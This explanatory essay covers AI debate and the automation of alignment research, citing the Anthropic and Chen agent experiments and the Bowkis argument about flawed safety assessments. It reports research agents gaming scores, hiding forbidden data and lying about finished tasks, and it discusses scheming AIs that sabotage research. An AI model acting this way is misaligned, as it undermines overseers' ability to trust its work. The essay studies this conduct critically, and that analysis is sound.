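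Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. They also recognized that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for hard moral questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked the same year whether truth has any advantage outside statements that are easy to fact-check.

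Judges who share a bias are a particular problem for debate. Irving gave an example under the 2025 post. Many organisations expect to rely on methods like debate when AI systems do safety research, and people tend to be hopeful about new safety schemes. A debater defending such a scheme could win by appealing to that optimism. UK AISI's open problems include finding debate methods that withstand such systematic human error. One idea is to stop debaters from consulting people on questions that people reliably get wrong, without knowing in advance which questions those are.

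Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them, in debates chosen because the tricks had already swayed an AI judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Researchers can detect this on math problems, but on conceptual questions they can't tell a judge who has been talked into a mistake from one who has learned something.

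Arcadia's researchers start with verifiable tasks because a method that fails there will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. But a method that succeeds on verifiable tasks may still fail on fuzzy ones. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to such methods and so hide the ways they fail. It is also unclear whether reading a debate helps people judge even a closely related question. When Carro and colleagues tested people on a different statement about the topic they had just read a debate on, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

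### But philosophers already argue this way

The case for trying debate anyway is that no other method has worked better. Cooper and colleagues define conceptual questions as those on which people make progress by debating arguments. A judge who hears the best case on each side should be better informed than one who hears a single AI defend its own answer.

Evidence from human discussions supports using debate to judge arguments more than to settle conclusions. Discussion brought Cooper and colleagues' raters close to agreement on most critiques, but it barely changed the views of the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. So having AIs debate whether a particular objection succeeds seems more promising than having them debate whether advanced AI will be safe.

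The game also leaves out much of what makes discussion among philosophers useful, such as conceding a point, revising a view and coming back a year later with a better one. In the original proposal, a debater who switches to a better answer halfway through loses, and Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people learning from each other. Anthropic's 2023 debate project had a looser format, in which the judge assessed the whole conversation instead of a single disputed point. The risk was that some questions could take enormous resources to resolve, or be impossible to resolve. The researchers still trained that judge on questions whose answers they knew.

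Nobody may be able to answer many questions about superhuman AI yet. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so and can justify it, though debate would be useless if that answer always won. Developers would notice if debaters always said they didn't know, but they might not notice a debater confidently answering a question that nobody can settle if the opposing debater can't persuade the judge that it can't be settled.

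## What does the gap mean for automating AI safety research?

AI companies plan to hand much of their research to AI systems, although nobody yet has a reliable way to grade arguments about superhuman AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it could also do alignment research. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

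The main argument for automating safety research is that it would be faster. AI could greatly accelerate the work of making models more capable, and Carlsmith fears that if making them safe still depends on a small number of people, those people won't have enough time. He also wants developers to hold back, but worries that a long pause will be hard to achieve.

### Automating the checkable research first

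In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith aims for an AI that does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, possibly with people still supervising it. Such an AI would be well short of superintelligence. He argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build this weaker system, which would then help them finish that work faster.

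He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **"Number go up"** | They see whether a metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of flattery or cheating |
| **"Normal science"** | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model |
| **Conceptual research** | They think and argue about it | Working out how an AI might become dangerous, or criticizing a plan that nobody can test yet |

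Carlsmith would automate the first two kinds first. Much of today's alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Alignment experiments also run at the speed of computers and often need less computing power than experiments on making models more capable. Developers could then use a huge amount of this automated work to find out how far they can trust AI with conceptual research.

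Researchers could test methods of supervising AI without settling any open philosophical question. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded under one method of supervision and failed under another, that would be evidence about which method lets people supervise work they don't understand. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those readers catch them.

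The plan would be circular if developers had to solve most of the conceptual problems themselves before they could build an AI to solve them. Carlsmith argues that developers could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics. He is cautiously optimistic that his target won't require any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. But he grants that someone would still have the conceptual task of combining many kinds of evidence into an estimate of how dangerous the system is before developers rely on it.

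### Checking the research or the researcher

People can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work itself, which Carlsmith calls *output-focused* evaluation, or the process that produced it, which he calls *process-focused* evaluation. For example, a physicist might check the claims in a string theory textbook. Someone who can't follow the physics might instead look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at how the publisher reviewed it.

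Most real judgements use both. A detective who hears a long, consistent alibi may believe it partly because she doubts that the suspect could invent so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

The gap makes it harder for experts to grade an AI's research the way they grade a colleague's. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right. An AI that developers have trained on approval may have learned to produce work that earns a good grade whether or not it is right, so experts need to read its work more closely. Alignment experts also disagree about which existing research is good, so whether an AI's research matches that of the top experts depends on which experts judge it.

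People can't check conceptual work well by reading it, so they have to rely more on evaluating the process that produced it. Developers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1, see whether the skill carries over to difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't mark the answers. They could also look inside the model for signs of deception. Carlsmith thinks such studies could be very informative as long as the AI isn't *scheming*, by which he means seeking power while hiding it. A scheming AI could behave well in every study, sabotage its research, or withhold good ideas.

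Even if models aren't scheming, extrapolating from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 is the same kind of inference as extrapolating from today's models to much smarter ones. Automated experiments can provide more data, but someone still has to judge whether the harder problems are different in kind.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

Anthropic tested an easy case of this plan in April 2026. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, and asked them to improve a metric called "performance gap recovered". Each copy could run code, share findings with the others on a forum, and submit ideas to a server that scored each one.

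Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. According to Anthropic, the agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison is better evidence of the agents' value for money than of their skill. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. But a lab that wants the highest score for its money would clearly choose the agents.

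The best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't seen, recovering 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on math but made coding performance worse. The best method brought no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, the production model, though Anthropic tested only one idea on that model. The company observed that its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

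The agents also tried to game the score. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another was supposed to get a model to predict whether code was correct, but found that it could run the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They were fairly easy to catch, since anyone who reads the method can see that it doesn't use the teacher.

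In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the score harder to game. Their agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, with three to five benchmarks for each. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model on the hidden benchmark too.

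For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, without a chance to test and revise it. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could iterate and the winning method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't help them.

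A monitoring system flagged cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid their use of forbidden data.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. The agents need little conceptual judgement because people have already decided what counts as deception and which tests measure it. Chen and colleagues make no claim about research without such tests.

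### The safety assessment that nobody can check

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automation could go badly wrong even if the agents' experiments are good and no agent is scheming. Their argument has five steps:

1. Before deploying a new AI, a developer needs an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the AI isn't scheming.
2. Producing one involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
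3. People will therefore make errors in the assessment that they don't notice, and so will AIs that learned from people's feedback.
4. In AI-made research, such errors will probably be harder to spot than in human research.
5. Developers can't rely on later results to expose the errors in time, because the result that exposes one may be a catastrophe.

If all five hold, a developer could deploy a dangerous AI after a thorough and honest review had found it safe. That is worse than failing to find a solution, because a developer who knows it has failed can stop.

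The assessment matters so much because, under the plan, people and the current AI produce the evidence that the next AI is safe, and that AI then helps assess its successor. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time. The assessments may well not be independent, because an AI that wrongly passed its own assessment would help write the next one.

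The second step includes deciding how well results from a stand-in experiment apply to the new model, how to combine many results into one probability, and which lines of research deserve money and time. Early on, people would do most of this while agents ran the experiments. Later, agents would propose the research directions and metrics, and people would act more like a funding body that reads reports from its grantees. If an agent then designed a flawed metric, the flaw would affect every later project that optimized for it.

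For the fourth step, the paper's abstract gives four reasons:

- **Pressure to please reviewers.** Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. If training eliminates those 90 kinds of error, the reviewers will find nothing wrong with the agent's next papers, which still contain the other 10.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.
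- **Arguments people can't follow.** A solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human reviewer has.
- **Shared errors.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they may all go wrong in the same place.

The body of the paper adds a fifth reason, that agents can produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

The argument about reviewers fits the experiments in which training on human approval made wrong answers harder to spot. The evidence about current research agents is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misreport their work, but they include only the cases that somebody caught.

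### Ten studies with one flaw

Combining evidence deserves a closer look, because an assessment can fail here even if every study in it is sound. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is safe. An agent designs ten tests. A safe model always passes each test, and an unsafe one passes a third of the time, so every pass triples the odds that the model is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by:

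*3¹⁰ = 59,049*

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If an unsafe model that passes one test is certain to pass the other nine for the same reason, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and they only triple the odds that the model is safe.

The realistic case lies in between, because the developer usually doesn't know whether the tests share a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that lets any model pass all ten tests. An unsafe model then has at least a 5% chance of passing them all. A safe model always passes them, so ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most 1 / 0.05 = 20.

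| How the ten tests are related | Ten passes multiply the odds by | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59,049 | 0.002% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | About 20 | About 5% |
| Certain to fail together | 3 | 25% |

In the middle row, the risk would stay at about 5% whether the developer ran a hundred tests or a million, because all of them would share the same possible flaw. To reduce that risk, the developer needs to test the assumption itself or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

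Banks ran into a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. They used data from years when house prices had mostly risen to estimate how often mortgages would default at the same time. When prices fell across the country, loans that had looked independent failed together. Bowkis and colleagues describe how safety evidence could fail in the same way. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

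Agents seem prone to thinking alike. When Anthropic didn't give its nine agents different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The score revealed the problem, and a vague hint to each agent was enough to fix it, but a safety assessment has no score that would reveal such a problem.

A natural reply is that people will trust AI-made research less than human research. They would notice some bad papers, assume there are more, and give a million AI papers the weight of a few thousand human ones. On this view, the likely harm from automation is wasted effort, because people would mostly keep their original opinions.

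That will probably happen to some extent, but discounting each study separately doesn't solve the problem. If the developer in the example lets each pass multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, ten passes still multiply them by about 58, nearly three times the correct figure, and a hundred passes multiply them by about 4 × 10¹⁷. The developer has to limit the total weight of the evidence, and the right limit depends on the chance of a shared flaw, which is a conceptual question.

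Having an agent select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then depend on the agent's judgement of what is important. Debate between AIs doesn't solve this yet either, because existing methods don't correctly recombine subclaims whose probabilities rise and fall together.

### Does capabilities research have the same problem?

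Critics of plans like Carlsmith's argue that alignment research is inherently harder to automate than research on making AI more capable. A company can eventually judge its capabilities research by revenue, but revenue is a poor test of alignment because a model that is waiting for a chance to seize power could sell as well as a safe one. Alignment may have no comparable test that is safe to run, as Griffin argued. Without one, people have to rely on their own fallible judgement.

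Carlsmith replies that capabilities research needs judgement too. Its researchers interpret confusing data and decide which experiments are worth running, and a flattering AI could talk them into a bad plan as easily as it could a safety team. Companies also want AI to find medicines and write business strategies, tasks that are also hard to grade. They will therefore spend heavily on solving the evaluation problem, and alignment researchers may be able to use what they learn.

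He finds this only partly reassuring, because alignment allows no second try. Companies might also automate AI research first and turn to biology only later, when little time is left and the models are already dangerous.

A company that wants an AI with good judgement about drugs can eventually compare the AI's choices with what happened to patients. Methods developed this way could transfer to alignment only if they also work without that comparison, and the companies paying for them have no reason to require this. The incentive argument is therefore stronger for normal science than for the conceptual questions that worry Carlsmith most.

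### What has the AI missed?

Suppose an AI reviews a safety plan and lists five flaws. A researcher can check each one, and developers could train the AI by rewarding it for the real ones. If the AI instead says the plan looks good, the researcher has no specific flaw to check. The same training could produce an AI that always finds easy flaws but never the one that matters, and its record would still look perfect to the developers.

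Other fields have this problem too. A company that asks an AI for a better language model design can test the designs it suggests, but not the ones it misses. If the AI misses a better design, the company only ends up with a less efficient model than it could have had, but an overlooked flaw in a safety plan is still there when someone carries out the plan.

Defenders of automation can argue that an AI is worth using if it misses no more flaws than a good human reviewer would, even if it doesn't find them all. Developers can partly measure this by planting flaws. If experts hide 20 in a set of plans, and the AI finds 17 while human reviewers find 12, the AI is better at finding flaws like those. But experts can only plant flaws they can think of, so the result is weak evidence of how well the AI finds flaws that every human reviewer would miss.

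### Will training on checkable work carry over?

Developers might not need to check fuzzy work if skill at checkable work carries over to it. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical of the evidence for this so far. Models write well, and writing is a fuzzy task, but people can judge writing reliably and have given models plenty of feedback on it. Models' success at writing therefore doesn't show that skill carries over to tasks that people judge badly.

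In their example, a developer wants an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and has it practice by predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An AI that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, it has learned to predict the results of poor tests. The developer can't tell which happened without being able to judge the experiments the AI designs.

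AI's research judgement appears to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment based on difficult moments in real research sessions, where a person had to decide what to do next. Claude's choice matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This experiment is closer to conceptual work than a coding benchmark is, but as with any rating of research taste, the result depends on who decides which next step was good.

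Anthropic hopes its agents will find a much better way to train strong models with weak supervision, which it could then use to train agents on fuzzier skills, such as scoping a research project. This is a small-scale version of Carlsmith's plan, and it depends on the method carrying over from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one. The agents' best method lost half its effect between chat and coding, even though both have answer keys.

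### Help with part of the work

The most practical reply is that AI can help a great deal with safety research even if the gap remains. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct labels. Cooper and colleagues similarly found that models from 2025 judged arguments hardly any better when they thought for longer.

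Leike is still optimistic. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and agents can work on those. An agent that lacks taste can try many ideas, discard the dull results, and repeat the interesting experiments to see whether the results hold up. Choices that require taste take up only a small part of his colleagues' time, so automating the engineering alone would free most of their time. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

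Those tools are useful, but the share of time spent on judgement won't stay small. A researcher who spends four hours a week judging the results of four experiments would need 400 hours a week to judge 400 with the same care. She would either become the bottleneck or read less carefully, and Bowkis and colleagues fear the latter.

A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that an agent makes dozens of small judgements in any long task, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention, so people can't keep taste for themselves as a separate stage of research. If copies of one model make all those choices, they may leave out the same things everywhere. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results, but a copy with the same blind spot will confirm the result even if it is wrong.

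Partial automation is therefore safest where people can check the finished product without retracing every choice that led to it. For example, they can check a training method reasonably well by testing whether it reduces deception on a secret benchmark, but to check a survey of 300 experiments that concludes the next model is safe, they would have to retrace the choices behind it.

### How much of the research does AI already lead?

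Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic made the estimate.

The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the level just below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No category reached full autonomy, but more than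 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic's models thus supplied the ratings for a claim about Anthropic's models. With 15,000 tasks, chance in which tasks were chosen should matter little, but a large sample does not correct for a rater that consistently gives AI too much credit. Other studies have found that AI judges favour work by their own model family. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, if the same rater scored both months.

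Researchers could check the figure by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves, without seeing Claude's ratings. With 300 tasks, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 26% from 15%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data, and that they will monitor metrics like this one. It is uncertain how much the evaluators could publish, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

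Even an accurate figure would show only who did the work, not how good it was. It also covers AI research and development in general. When an agent leads a project to make training faster, the next benchmark run shows whether it worked, but people or another copy of the agent have to judge a project on whether the next model can be trusted.
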